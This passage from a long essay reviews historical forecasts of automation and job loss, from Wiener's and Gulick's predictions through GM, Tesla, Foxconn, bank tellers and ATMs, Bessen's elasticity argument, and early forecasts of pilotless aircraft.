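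Some occupations have kept little human work. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do, but four occupations in their data lost too many workers to fit that assumption: telephone operators and the operators of lathes, textile machines and miscellaneous office machines. Automation and foreign trade were the likely causes. The general link between expertise and employment holds with or without these four. But when Autor and Thompson looked only at the loss of routine tasks, the effect of rising expertise on employment was close to zero with the four included and about ten times as large without them. They also had to leave typists, mail carriers and bank tellers out of that test, because every task in those jobs counted as routine, leaving no other work whose expertise they could measure. The results for routine tasks therefore describe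 occupations that kept some human work, and can't show which occupations will keep it.

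## Factory workers: do the machines pay in daily use?

In November 1946 the American business magazine *Fortune* published "Machines Without Men", a plan for a factory with nobody on the production floor. Companies have tried to build such factories ever since, and most of the famous attempts went badly. The problem was usually deployment. Robots that could weld a car body or fit a part stopped too often, cost too much to maintain or could not handle changes to the product. Yet American factories employ about a third fewer people than in 1979, so the failed plants are only part of the history.

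### Forecasts of the empty factory

The plan came from two Canadians who had worked on wartime radar, the inventor Eric Leaver and the physicist J. J. Brown. In the system Noble describes in *Forces of Production*, sensors such as thermometers and photoelectric cells would send readings to a computer. Control units would turn the computer's results into commands and use feedback to check that the machines had carried them out. Conveyors, machine tools and "hand-arm machines", now called industrial robots, would do the physical work. An engineer would draw a part and list the steps for making it. The computer would then direct everything from cutting to packaging, and only managers and technicians would remain.

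Leaver and Brown thought all the devices already existed in reasonably efficient form. Their examples included ENIAC, an early electronic computer that weighed 30 tons and could store twenty ten-digit numbers, according to The American Interest. They expected "waves of temporary unemployment" and proposed retraining and a working week of two or three days. They set no date, so their timing can't be scored. Leaver tried to build part of the plan, and in 1947 he patented a system that controlled a machine tool from a recording of the operation. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Eric William Leaver* reports that he could not find risk capital in Canada, that makers of conventional machine tools resisted the system, and that his American licensees never fully developed it.

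Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, expected something much worse. In a letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, Wiener (1949) predicted "the factory without employees" and gave car assembly as his example. He guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, but that large-scale unemployment might come within two years if a war drew workers into the armed forces. Wiener had just refused to advise a large corporation on such machinery, and he offered the union his help instead. A year later the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* (reprinted by Afflictor) quoted him predicting a "decade or more of ruin and despair".

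The later end of Wiener's range was 1969, or 1975 with a 30 percent margin. Unemployment fell to 3.4 percent in the late 1960s, and factories added 4 million jobs between February 1961 and August 1969, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, so his forecast scores "not yet". The two-year version is harder to judge because the Korean War began ten months after the letter, but Wiener seems to have had a third world war in mind. Brozen (1966) remarked in *Automation* that the decade of ruin appeared to have been postponed by at least 17 years.

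*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* attributes Wiener's error to relying on a single strong argument, that employers will fire people once machines can do their work. Wiener gave little weight to the jobs that cheaper production creates elsewhere. A commenter on the piece replied that Wiener meant machines that replace ordinary human judgement, which had not yet been invented, so events had not refuted him. Wiener's letter to Reuther supports this reading, since in it he writes of replacing labour at the level of judgement. The reply defends his reasoning, but his timing was still wrong, because he thought engineers could build the machines with the equipment of 1949.

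### Gulick's 7.5 million workers

The most precise forecast came from Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, at a Manhattan dinner for managers where Wiener was the guest of honour. The dinner probably took place in late 1950. It can't have been before February of that year, when Remington Rand bought the firm developing the UNIVAC computer, because a Remington Rand executive told the diners about his company's new machine. Time reported that Gulick thought machines could replace 78.4 percent of the men in factories with more than 100 employees, and 16.5 percent of white-collar staff. He estimated that they would replace some 7.5 million workers within ten years.

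The percentages are claims about capability, while the 7.5 million is a claim about jobs and the only one with a date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis each have an official series covering the period. The latter's series, *Full-time equivalent employees*, converts part-time jobs into full-time ones. The last column marks the end of a 30 percent margin.

| Manufacturing employment, millions | 1950 | 1960 | 1963 |
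|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in November | 14.76 | 15.11 | 15.68 |
| Full-time equivalents, whole year | 15.11 | 16.19 | 16.48 |

Employment rose on both measures, even though November 1960 fell in a recession. The totals include clerks and managers at manufacturing firms, so they could hide losses on the shop floor, and workers replaced by machines might have found other jobs in the same plant. But if 7.5 million factory workers had lost their jobs, manufacturers would have needed to create nearly 8 million others to reach the 1960 total. In the mid-1950s, Time's *The Brain Builders* reported that the number of office workers had also risen, from 5.1 million to 8.1 million in ten years, although automation had gone furthest in offices.

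American factories eventually lost more jobs than Gulick had predicted, shedding 8.1 million between June 1979 and early 2010. The losses came about half a century later than he forecast, and machines were only one of the causes. He was partly right about the mechanism, because machines did take over much routine production. But he told the diners that machines could already do most of it, and in 1950 they could not.

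### The warning of 1964 and the reply of 1966

The March 1964 memorandum warning of mass unemployment came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists. They saw revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for computers combined with automatic machinery. Productivity had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year for three years, and they expected it to grow faster. Unemployment had stayed high since the 1958 recession. They concluded that machines were already making more than people could buy, and asked President Lyndon Johnson for a guaranteed income for everyone. Time's *The Cybernated Generation* similarly said that, on even the most moderate estimates, millions would have to adjust to "nonfunctional" lives.

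President Johnson's National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress disagreed with this view in 1966. It blamed unemployment on weak demand, which the government could strengthen through its budget. Its survey of the 36 largest industries found that automation was spreading more slowly than anecdotes suggested. In 16 of those industries, the commission expected no automation in the next ten years.

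Employers were short of workers by the time the commission reported. The commission was right that three years of fast productivity growth and a slow recovery did not amount to an economic transformation. But spending on the Vietnam War helped to bring unemployment down, so the late 1960s were an imperfect test of how the economy would have performed in peacetime. A survey of whole industries also revealed little about individual trades, and automatic control was already removing jobs quickly in at least one industry.

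### Oil refineries

*Fortune* had introduced Leaver and Brown's plan as a way to make a factory "as cleanly automatic as a chemical plant". Chemical plants and oil refineries are well suited to automation. Liquids flow through pipes, so no machine has to pick up a part, turn it and line it up with another. Readings of temperature, pressure and flow provide most of the information needed to control the process. A refinery also makes a few products in very large volumes, which spreads the cost of the controls.

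Computers still took more than a decade to spread. At first they collected readings, did the calculations and printed instructions for human operators, who adjusted the valves. Later systems adjusted the valves directly. Noble dates the first digital computer designed for running a plant to March 1959, at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. By 1964 American refiners had about a hundred computers in use or on order, and by the end of the decade automatic control covered 70 to 80 percent of operations in a modern plant. Early systems worked poorly when the plant changed, so in the 1970s companies began to design new plants around the computers. Operators who competed with the machines found that they could do the job as well, but could not keep it up all day without strain.

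Refinery managers advised one another in a trade journal to tell operators that computers were unlikely to eliminate any jobs soon. The number of production workers in American refineries then fell 27 percent, from 112,500 in 1957 to 81,900 in 1964. At Humble Oil's refinery in Baytown, Texas, total employment fell from 6,752 in 1948 to 3,816 in 1962. Companies made some of these cuts by not replacing people who left. They also found that supervisors could keep an automated refinery running during a strike, so the union lost most of its power to resist. Computers can't explain all of the decline, since Baytown was shrinking before they arrived, but other new equipment probably contributed. Noble cites a study in which production jobs fell two years after three of the four years of heavy investment.

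### Ford's one-year rule

Car makers had to move solid parts, which is harder. Rough Type's *Dawn of the automatic age* explains that machines at Ford already did much of the cutting and pressing, but workers still carried pieces from one machine to the next. In April 1947 the Ford executive Delmar Harder set up an Automation Department to mechanise the carrying. Press's *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* quotes the historian David Hounshell on Harder's rule that a device had to cost less than $3,000, slightly more than a worker's annual wages, and pay for itself within a year. In practice each device had to eliminate at least one worker's job.

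By October 1948 the department had approved about 500 devices at a total cost of $3 million and expected them to eliminate 1,000 jobs. The average cost was $6,000 per device, twice Harder's limit, so either the rule had exceptions or the two accounts differ in how devices were counted. The expected cost per job eliminated was $3,000, close to what the rule implied.

Harder's test compares the price of a machine with what it saves each year:

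payback in years = cost of the machine ÷ (wages saved per year − extra running costs per year)

A $3,000 device that saves $3,000 a year in wages and needs no upkeep pays for itself in one year. If repairs and technicians' time cost $1,500 a year, it takes two years. If they cost $3,000 a year, the device never pays for itself, however well it does the task. Ford bought simple devices that paid for themselves, but General Motors (GM) later spent far more on machines that often failed to recover their cost.

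### General Motors in the 1980s

GM tried the first industrial robot, the Unimate, in 1961. At a factory near Trenton, New Jersey, it lifted red-hot door handles from a die-casting machine, and workers were glad to be rid of the task. Few American manufacturers followed, because labour was plentiful and robots were expensive and unproven.

Roger Smith, who became GM's chief executive in 1981, wanted robots on a much larger scale. Japanese companies were selling reliable small cars at prices GM could not match, and Smith blamed GM's labour costs. The new factories were supposed to build more and better cars, and to build them more cheaply than any competitor. The Tuck School of Business's *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of the strategy at close to $45 billion, but that figure is too high for automation alone. GM's finance chief used it in 1986 for everything the company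 had spent on its car business since 1980, which would include new models and buildings.

GM's showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. Reporters soon heard of robots spraying paint on each other instead of the cars, and the plant ran well below its planned speed. In November 1986 The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that GM's two newest plants in the Detroit area needed substantially more workers and were less productive than many of its American rivals' older factories. Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem."

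GM had also planned to build its next family cars without a moving assembly line. Driverless carriers would move each car body between computer-controlled workstations, and could hold back a faulty car without stopping the rest. The engineers could not get the computers and carriers working in time, so GM went back to the ordinary line. It cut the first stage of its Saturn project in Tennessee from 500,000 cars a year to 200,000. The Saginaw Vanguard plant in Michigan, which GM designed to make axle parts with almost no workers on the floor, closed in the early 1990s.

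In 1986 GM made 11.7 vehicles per employee, while Ford made 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. The comparison with Toyota is unfair, because GM made over two-thirds of its own parts and Toyota bought far more from suppliers. James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared the same assembly tasks at different plants in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990). Assembling a car took 31 hours of work at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and 16 at Toyota's plant in Takaoka, so GM could have avoided about half of its assembly labour without any new invention.

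The most awkward comparison for Smith was with NUMMI, a joint venture that GM and Toyota opened in 1984 in a closed GM plant in Fremont, California. Toyota ran it with mostly former GM workers and relatively little advanced machinery. It needed 19 hours per car and had the best productivity and quality of any GM plant in the United States. Workers stopped the line to fix faults where they arose, kept small stocks of parts and helped to redesign their own jobs.

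NUMMI also had new managers, a car that Toyota had already learned to build, and workers who had lost their jobs once, so the comparison can't prove that robots made GM's other plants worse. But it shows that most of the gap with Japan could be closed without robots, so even robots that worked perfectly would have been an expensive way to close it. Robert Lutz, an executive at several American car makers, explained that GM replaced assembly workers with technicians, who cost much more, and also took on huge capital costs. In Harder's terms, the running costs cancelled out the savings.

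### Foxconn and Tesla

In 2011 Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, said the company would go from about 10,000 robots to a million within three years. Foxconn assembles iPhones and other electronics, mainly in China, and had roughly a million employees at the time. The press reported that its robots cost $20,000 to $25,000 each. At that price, a million would have cost $20 billion or more.

Foxconn never spent close to that much. In 2016, two years after the deadline, it had about 40,000 of its own robots in China, or 4 percent of the target. Phones are hard for robots to assemble because they contain tiny screws and flexible cables, which people handle by touch, and because the design changes every year. Apple's engineers had similar trouble when they tried to automate assembly, particularly with the screws. Still, a local official said in 2016 that robots had helped Foxconn cut the workforce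 at a Kunshan factory from 110,000 to 50,000. Officials there were promoting automation, and demand for phones was also slowing, so it is unclear how many of those workers the robots replaced.

Tesla made the same mistake in the former NUMMI plant, which it bought in 2010. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised a factory so automated that it would look like an alien warship, and aimed to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla spent about $3.4 billion that year on plant and equipment for all its products. It built 2,425 Model 3s in total in the last three months of 2017.

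Tesla tore out a network of conveyor belts meant to carry parts through the factory, because it did not work. One robot was supposed to lay mats of fluffy glass fibre on top of battery packs, but it could not reliably pick up the mats. Engineers then checked what the mats were for and found that the car did not need them. In April 2018 Musk wrote that "excessive automation" had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla added workers and set up another assembly line in a large tent. It reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, six months late.

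Tesla kept its robots for welding and painting. Most car makers had divided the work the same way years earlier, with machines making the body and people fitting the seats, wiring and trim. A welding robot repeats the same movements on stiff metal, while a person fitting a wiring harness has to feed a floppy bundle of cables through a car that may have different options from the one before.

### What makes an automatic line expensive

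Stoppages multiply. If every station on a line has to work for the line to run, and stations fail independently, the share of time the line runs is the product of the stations' shares:

| Each station works | 10 stations | 50 stations | 100 stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% of the time | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Some of GM's new plants ran at half their capacity because of computer faults. If one failure stops the whole line, fifty stations that each work 98.6 percent of the time will produce only about half of what they could. Engineers can put a stock of parts between stations so that the others keep running, but stocks take up space and cost money. Workers help because they can recover from small faults without stopping. A worker who drops a screw picks up another, and one who gets a bent bracket sets it aside. A robot that drives screws perfectly may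 still need someone nearby for the one time in a thousand when the screw is missing.

Product changes raise the cost again. In a hypothetical phone factory, a robot costs $25,000, and the grippers, fixtures and programming for one phone cost another $25,000. The robot replaces a worker who earns $10,000 a year. If the phone never changed, the robot would pay for itself in five years, ignoring repairs. But if a new model each year requires new fixtures and programs, the factory spends $25,000 a year to save $10,000, so cheaper programming would help more than a cheaper robot. The worker needs only a few days of training on the new model.

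Companies also get little from a new machine until they reorganise the work around it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David traced this in the spread of electric motors. In steam-powered factories, one large engine turned shafts that ran the length of the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could place machines in the order of the work. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920.

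John Diebold, a consultant who popularised the word "automation", had identified the same problem in 1952, when he argued that an automatic factory required a company to redesign its process, and sometimes its product, instead of adding a few machines. He rejected the idea that computers would spread quickly through the economy. GM put robots into a production system that was already worse than Toyota's, and Tesla automated the fitting of a part it could have deleted.

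David's example suggests a lag of decades, but some new technologies may take less time. Factory owners had to wait for old buildings and steam engines to wear out before electric motors were worth the expense. A company that can improve the robots it already owns by installing software has much less to scrap.

### The decline in factory jobs

Factory employment in the United States peaked at 19.6 million in June 1979. By October 2026 it was 12.7 million, according to EconDash, a fall of 35 percent. Manufacturing's share of all jobs outside farming fell from 32 percent in 1953 to about 8 percent, partly because people spent more of their growing incomes on services. American factories now make roughly twice as much as in 1979, by the Federal Reserve's index, so each worker produces about three times as much. Some of that growth comes from statisticians counting faster computers as more output,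 and the increase in most other industries is smaller.

The timing of the job losses doesn't fit steady automation. Factory employment fell by 11 percent in the 21 years after the peak, then by 34 percent between July 2000 and early 2010. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to the United States grew rapidly. The decade also included two recessions.

To separate the causes, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe. Using European adoption helps rule out that American firms bought robots because of local troubles. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages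 by about 0.4 percent, and that robots had eliminated about 400,000 jobs by 2007, including jobs at shops and other local businesses as well as in factories.

American manufacturing lost about 4 million jobs over those years, so robots account for at most a tenth of the decline. That is a low estimate for automation as a whole, because it leaves out computer-controlled machine tools, conveyors and other equipment that has raised output per worker since Harder's day. The estimate is also uncertain. Comparing places shows only how much worse areas more exposed to robots did than others, so to get a national total, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to make assumptions about how many jobs cheaper goods created elsewhere.

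Competition from China probably eliminated more jobs in a shorter time. A separate 2016 study by Acemoglu and other economists estimated the loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, again in all industries. The two causes overlap, because a company under pressure from imports may automate to survive or close its least automated plant first. Reducing the competition doesn't necessarily bring the jobs back. After the United States raised tariffs in April 2025, factories lost another 72,000 jobs by the end of the year, according to RSM's *Manufacturing job losses continue*.

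Robots have had different effects in other countries. Across 17 rich countries, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) found that robots raised productivity without a clear effect on total hours worked, though low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell. In Germany, which has far more robots per worker than the United States, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots reduced factory jobs but that growth in services offset the loss. Factory work shrank much as English bootmaking had a century earlier, with young people entering other occupations while existing workers mostly kept their jobs and took on new tasks.

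### Dark factories and humanoid robots

A few factories now come close to the one Leaver and Brown imagined. People call them "dark" factories because the machines can work without lights. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since 2001, and can leave them running unattended for up to 30 days. In 2024 the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a highly automated factory in Beijing that can make 10 million phones a year. Xiaomi designs both the phones and much of the production equipment, so it can change one to suit the other, as Diebold recommended. Both companies still need people to maintain the machines and plan the work.

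Such plants are still unusual. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed in factories worldwide in 2024, more than half of them in China. In that one year, all companies together installed more than half as many robots as Gou had aimed for at his own. Chinese manufacturers still employ around 100 million people.

Humanoid robots are an attempt to avoid the cost of redesign. A machine with arms, hands and legs could in principle take over a worker's place on an existing line and learn new tasks through software. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported on one of the longest trials so far, at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its robots ran for about 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures and contributed to some 30,000 cars. The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small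 space, broke down most often. Ordinary robots can also load stiff metal parts in a fixed place, so the trial tested endurance more than the ability to handle the soft and irregular parts that Tesla's robots could not.

UBTech, a large Chinese maker of humanoids, said in early 2026 that its robots were 30 to 50 percent as productive as people, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. That may be enough for some buyers. A robot that works at 40 percent of a person's speed but runs for 20 hours a day does as much work as a person does in an eight-hour shift. Whether it passes Harder's test then depends on its price, how long it lasts and how often it needs a technician. Manufacturers have published much less about those costs than about what the robots can do.

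## When cheaper output creates more work

Whether labour-saving machines increase or reduce an industry's jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper. In several industries, customers bought so much more that employment grew for decades while machines took over more of the work. American factories have lost jobs since 1979 because output per worker grew faster than sales.

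### Price elasticity and jobs

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Economists call demand elastic when this figure is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives a rule for employment from this. Let *A* be output per worker, *w* the wage, *p* the price and *Q* the quantity customers buy. If wages are the only cost and competition keeps the price down to cost, then

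*p* = *w* ÷ *A*, and workers needed = *Q* ÷ *A*

When *A* rises by 1 percent, the price falls by about 1 percent. Sales then rise by about ε percent, where ε is the elasticity, but each unit takes 1 percent less labour. So for small changes:

percentage change in workers ≈ (ε − 1) × percentage change in output per worker

Employment rises if the price elasticity of demand (ε) is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Large changes compound, so doubling output per worker multiplies sales by 2 to the power ε.

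Suppose a workshop has 100 workers who each make 10 chairs a week. A new machine lets each of them make 20, and competition halves the price.

| Elasticity | Chairs sold per week | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 |

In practice, the elasticity usually has to be well above 1 to save the jobs, because wages are only part of the price. If wages make up 40 percent of the price and wood and rent make up the rest, a machine that halves the labor per chair lowers the price by only 20 percent. Sales have to double to keep all 100 workers, which takes an elasticity of about 3.1. A firm with no competitors may keep the saving as profit and sell no more chairs.

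Demand can also grow without a price cut if the technology makes a service better or faster, as digital images did for medical scans. The extra demand doesn't help workers if machines do the whole job, as they do for most of the text people put through free translation apps.

### Textiles, steel and cars

*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) shows that the rule can give opposite results for the same industry at different dates. The paper follows American cotton cloth from the early nineteenth century, steel from 1860 and motor vehicles from 1910. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies more than three times as much work. Consumption began to rise rapidly in cotton after the power loom in 1814, in steel after the Bessemer process in 1856 and in motor vehicles after Henry Ford's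 assembly line in 1913.

All three industries later shed workers. Mills making cotton and synthetic cloth had about 350,000 production workers in 1950, 120,000 in 1995 and 16,000 in 2011. Steelworks had 550,000 in 1950 and 100,000 in 2011. Employment in car making peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles. Output per hour had been rising all along, by an average of 2.9 percent a year in cotton from 1820 to 1995, but customers stopped responding to lower prices:

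| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value some uses of a good much more than others. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes per person. As the price falls, the family buys spare shirts and then curtains. Eventually it has nearly all the cloth it wants, and further price cuts increase sales only a little.

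A hypothetical town shows how this first adds jobs and then removes them. Its people have 1,000 possible uses a day for a bolt of cloth, worth between $0 and $100 and spread evenly across that range. They buy a bolt for every use worth more than the price. Weavers earn $100 a day and wages are the only cost, so a $90 bolt takes nine-tenths of a day to weave.

| Price of a bolt | Bolts sold per day | Weavers needed |
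|---|---|---|
| $90 | 100 | 90 |
| $70 | 300 | 210 |
| $50 | 500 | 250 |
| $30 | 700 | 210 |
| $10 | 900 | 90 |

The looms improve with each row, but the number of jobs rises over the first three rows and falls over the last three. Either set of rows alone would give a misleading picture of how better looms affect employment.

Bessen calls the estimated elasticities very rough. His model uses only output per hour to explain how much cloth and steel and how many vehicles each person bought. Incomes rose over the same decades, so the model can't cleanly separate the effect of lower prices from that of higher incomes. It fits the data very closely, but a curve that rises and levels off is fairly easy to fit once the data are known.

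Foreign competition also contributed to the decline. Bessen attributes 71 percent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80 percent of the steel jobs, to productivity growing faster than demand. For textile jobs lost after 1995, the share is only about a third, because the mills' main customers, American clothing makers, were losing sales to foreign rivals.

The evidence from computers is weaker. Between 1984 and 2007, heavier computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing and job growth of about 1 percent a year in other industries. That fits the idea that demand for manufactured goods was closer to its limit. But once Bessen controlled for lasting differences between industries, computer use was associated with lower employment growth in both groups, especially in manufacturing.

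A forecaster needs to know how much unmet demand is left more than how fast a technology is improving. If demand is elastic, faster progress adds jobs faster, as long as people still do part of the work. But a forecaster can't tell from a long record of rising employment how much unmet demand remains. Bessen thinks elasticities change slowly enough to be a fair guide for ten or twenty years, after which demand may be largely met.

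### Bank tellers and cash machines

The best-known example of a machine that seemed to create work is the automated teller machine (ATM). According to Fortune (2026), many people in the 1980s assumed bank tellers would soon be obsolete. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The total number of tellers stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010.

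ATMs saved labour. A transaction cost a bank 27 cents at an ATM and $1.07 with a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). The average number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to about 13. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

In 1984 J. David Roessner and colleagues at Georgia Tech forecast clerical employment in banking and insurance up to 2000, as Hunt and Hunt (1986) describe in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*. Roessner's team expected speech recognition, document scanners and artificial intelligence to cut the teller time needed for a given amount of business to 39 percent of its 1980 level. They assumed that banks' business would grow in a straight line, by 82 percent in twenty years. Their tables imply that the number of tellers would fall 29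 percent, from about 411,000 in 1980 to 290,000 in 2000. Hunt and Hunt objected that savings that large would lower prices and expand the market, an effect left out of the straight-line assumption.

No single count of tellers covers the whole period. The figures below for 1970 and 2010 come from the University of Michigan Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, and those for 1985 and 2002 come from Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). The 1995 figure is the American Bankers Association's, reported in American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage*. The latest figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* (2026), and the 2006 figure is from an earlier edition.

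| Year | Tellers in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 |
| 1985 | 500,000 |
| 1995 | 443,000 |
| 2002 | 527,000 |
| 2006 | 608,000 |
| 2010 | about 600,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |

By these counts, the popular story overstates how much ATMs increased teller employment. The number of tellers grew by about two-thirds between 1970 and 1985, when the country had only 60,000 ATMs. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of ATMs rose nearly sixfold, to 352,000, but the number of tellers rose by only 5 percent, while total employment rose by about a third.

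Teller numbers also dipped in the middle of the ATM boom. The bankers' association counted 12 percent fewer tellers in 1995 than a decade earlier. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, described banks managing growing assets with fewer workers, and attributed the decline in workers to bank failures, mergers and possibly ATMs. The association may have left out credit unions, in which case part of the later recovery only reflects a difference in counting.

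Banks also opened branches because many states relaxed their limits on branching in the 1980s and 1990s, as Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) and David Autor, whom Oks quotes, both point out. By Autor's figures, tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Branches have to increase by half to make up for losing a third of the tellers in each, so the new branches did little more than offset the loss. ATMs probably made small branches more profitable, but we can't tell from these figures how many would have opened anyway, so it is safer to say that teller jobs survived the ATM than that the ATM created more of them.

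Bank tellers have done much worse since 2010. Oks blames the smartphone, which let customers do their banking without visiting a branch. A 2003 law had helped make it possible to deposit cheques by phone, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent. Most of the decline was in wealthier areas, where customers were more likely to adopt digital banking early, which supports Oks's explanation. But payment cards and direct deposit of wages were already reducing visits to the counter, and teller numbers fell sharply again during the pandemic, so the smartphone was probably the main cause but not the only one.

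ATMs made it cheaper to serve customers who came to the bank. With phone banking, far fewer customers came, so lower costs at the branch could no longer bring in enough business to keep the tellers. The Bureau did not foresee how quickly this would happen. Its earlier edition projected 13 percent growth, to 689,000 tellers by 2016, because banks were opening branches in supermarkets and shopping malls. It also warned that electronic banking would reduce the need for tellers in the long run. The Bureau now expects 294,500 tellers by 2035.

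US Vice President J. D. Vance has played down fears about AI by saying there are more bank tellers today than when the ATM was created. Oks calls this wrong, based on a count of full-time tellers only. On broader counts the claim is narrowly true, with 339,200 tellers in 2025 against just under 300,000 in 1970. It is still misleading, because the occupation has lost 44 percent of its jobs since 2006.

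Roessner's forecast counts as "late". Even with a 30 percent margin added, its sixteen-year timeframe ended in late 2004, when teller numbers were rising. By 2025 they were about a third below their 1985 level, close to the fall he predicted but about 25 years late. He was partly right about the mechanism, because technology did cut the teller time each transaction needed. But he missed the growth in branches, and teller numbers eventually fell when customers stopped using branches.

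### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

People who lose work in a shrinking industry may find it in an occupation that didn't exist when they started working. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller dated new job titles by comparing successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of them. Bureau staff use the index to classify what people write on their census forms, and add new titles as they turn up. "Airplane designer" appeared in 1950, "conference planner" in 1990 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010.

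By one estimate, about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The census doesn't publish a headcount for every title, so the figure depends on assumptions about how many people in each occupation hold the new titles. Some new titles may also describe old work that has become more specialised.

"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations to find out where new work comes from. It classed a patent as automating if it resembled the tasks workers did, and as augmenting if it resembled what the occupation produced. New job titles appeared mainly in occupations with many augmenting patents and in occupations where demand was growing. Automating patents were associated with falling employment but not with new job titles. The losses from automation also appear to have grown since 1980,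 while the gains from augmentation have not.

### The lump of labour

The "lump of labour" fallacy is the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so any work a machine takes over leaves less for people. The British economist David Schloss named it in 1891 while writing about workmen who held back their output to leave enough work for others. It is a fallacy because lower costs leave customers with money to spend on more of the same product or on something else, and because people keep inventing new products and services. Handel's article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics extends this argument to single occupations, where an employer may give people new tasks when software takes over old ones.

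Recognising the fallacy gives us reason to doubt forecasts of permanent mass unemployment, but much less reason to doubt a forecast about a single role, as the handloom weavers showed. The people who lose the old jobs may not get the new ones. The review *AI and jobs* criticises most economic models for comparing the labour market before and after a change while leaving out the unemployment and mismatched skills in between. Mokyr and colleagues note on LSE's business blog that, by many estimates, labourers' wages in the Industrial Revolution took more than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

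The kind of new work also matters. Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller found that between 1940 and 1980 new work appeared mostly in middle-paid production and clerical occupations, for which a displaced factory worker or clerk had a fair chance of being qualified. Since 1980 it has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A teller who lost a job after 2010 would often have needed a degree to enter one of those professions, and would probably have taken a pay cut to move into services.

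## Pilots and soldiers: do opponents and missions stay the same?

Generals and ministers have forecast the end of the pilot since 1945, and similar forecasts about tank crews and infantry go back further. Many of these forecasts described the new weapon fairly well but assumed that the enemy and the mission would stay the same. Few people had anything to gain from making cash machines fail, but an enemy in war gains whenever a machine fails and can spend heavily to cause failures. Governments also change what they want their forces to do, sometimes within a few years of ordering a weapon.

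### Arnold and the next war

General Henry "Hap" Arnold commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War. In 1945 he said that heroes flying around in planes had just won a war, but the next one "may be fought by airplanes with no men in them at all". He told his listeners to throw out everything they had learned about aviation in war. Whiteman Air Force Base's *Evolution of airpower* reprints the remark.

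Arnold had seen early versions of such aircraft. In 1918 he worked on the Kettering Bug, a small pilotless biplane designed to fly a set distance and then dive. In 1944 Germany launched thousands of V-1 flying bombs at Britain. That year Arnold's forces packed worn-out bombers with explosives. Two-man crews took off in them and parachuted out, and operators then steered the planes by radio. The planes rarely hit their targets.

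The next American war began in Korea in 1950, and nearly all the aircraft had crews, though in 1952 the Navy sent six radio-controlled fighters loaded with explosives against North Korean targets. If Arnold was predicting what would happen in the next war, his forecast rates "not yet". But he said "may", and if we take that hedge into account, the timing can't be scored. His reasoning was partly right, since guided missiles later took over some of the bombers' work. Arnold also didn't plan as if pilots were finished. *AIR POWER*, a newspaper item from the time, reports that he called for a large, well-equipped air force after the Second World War.

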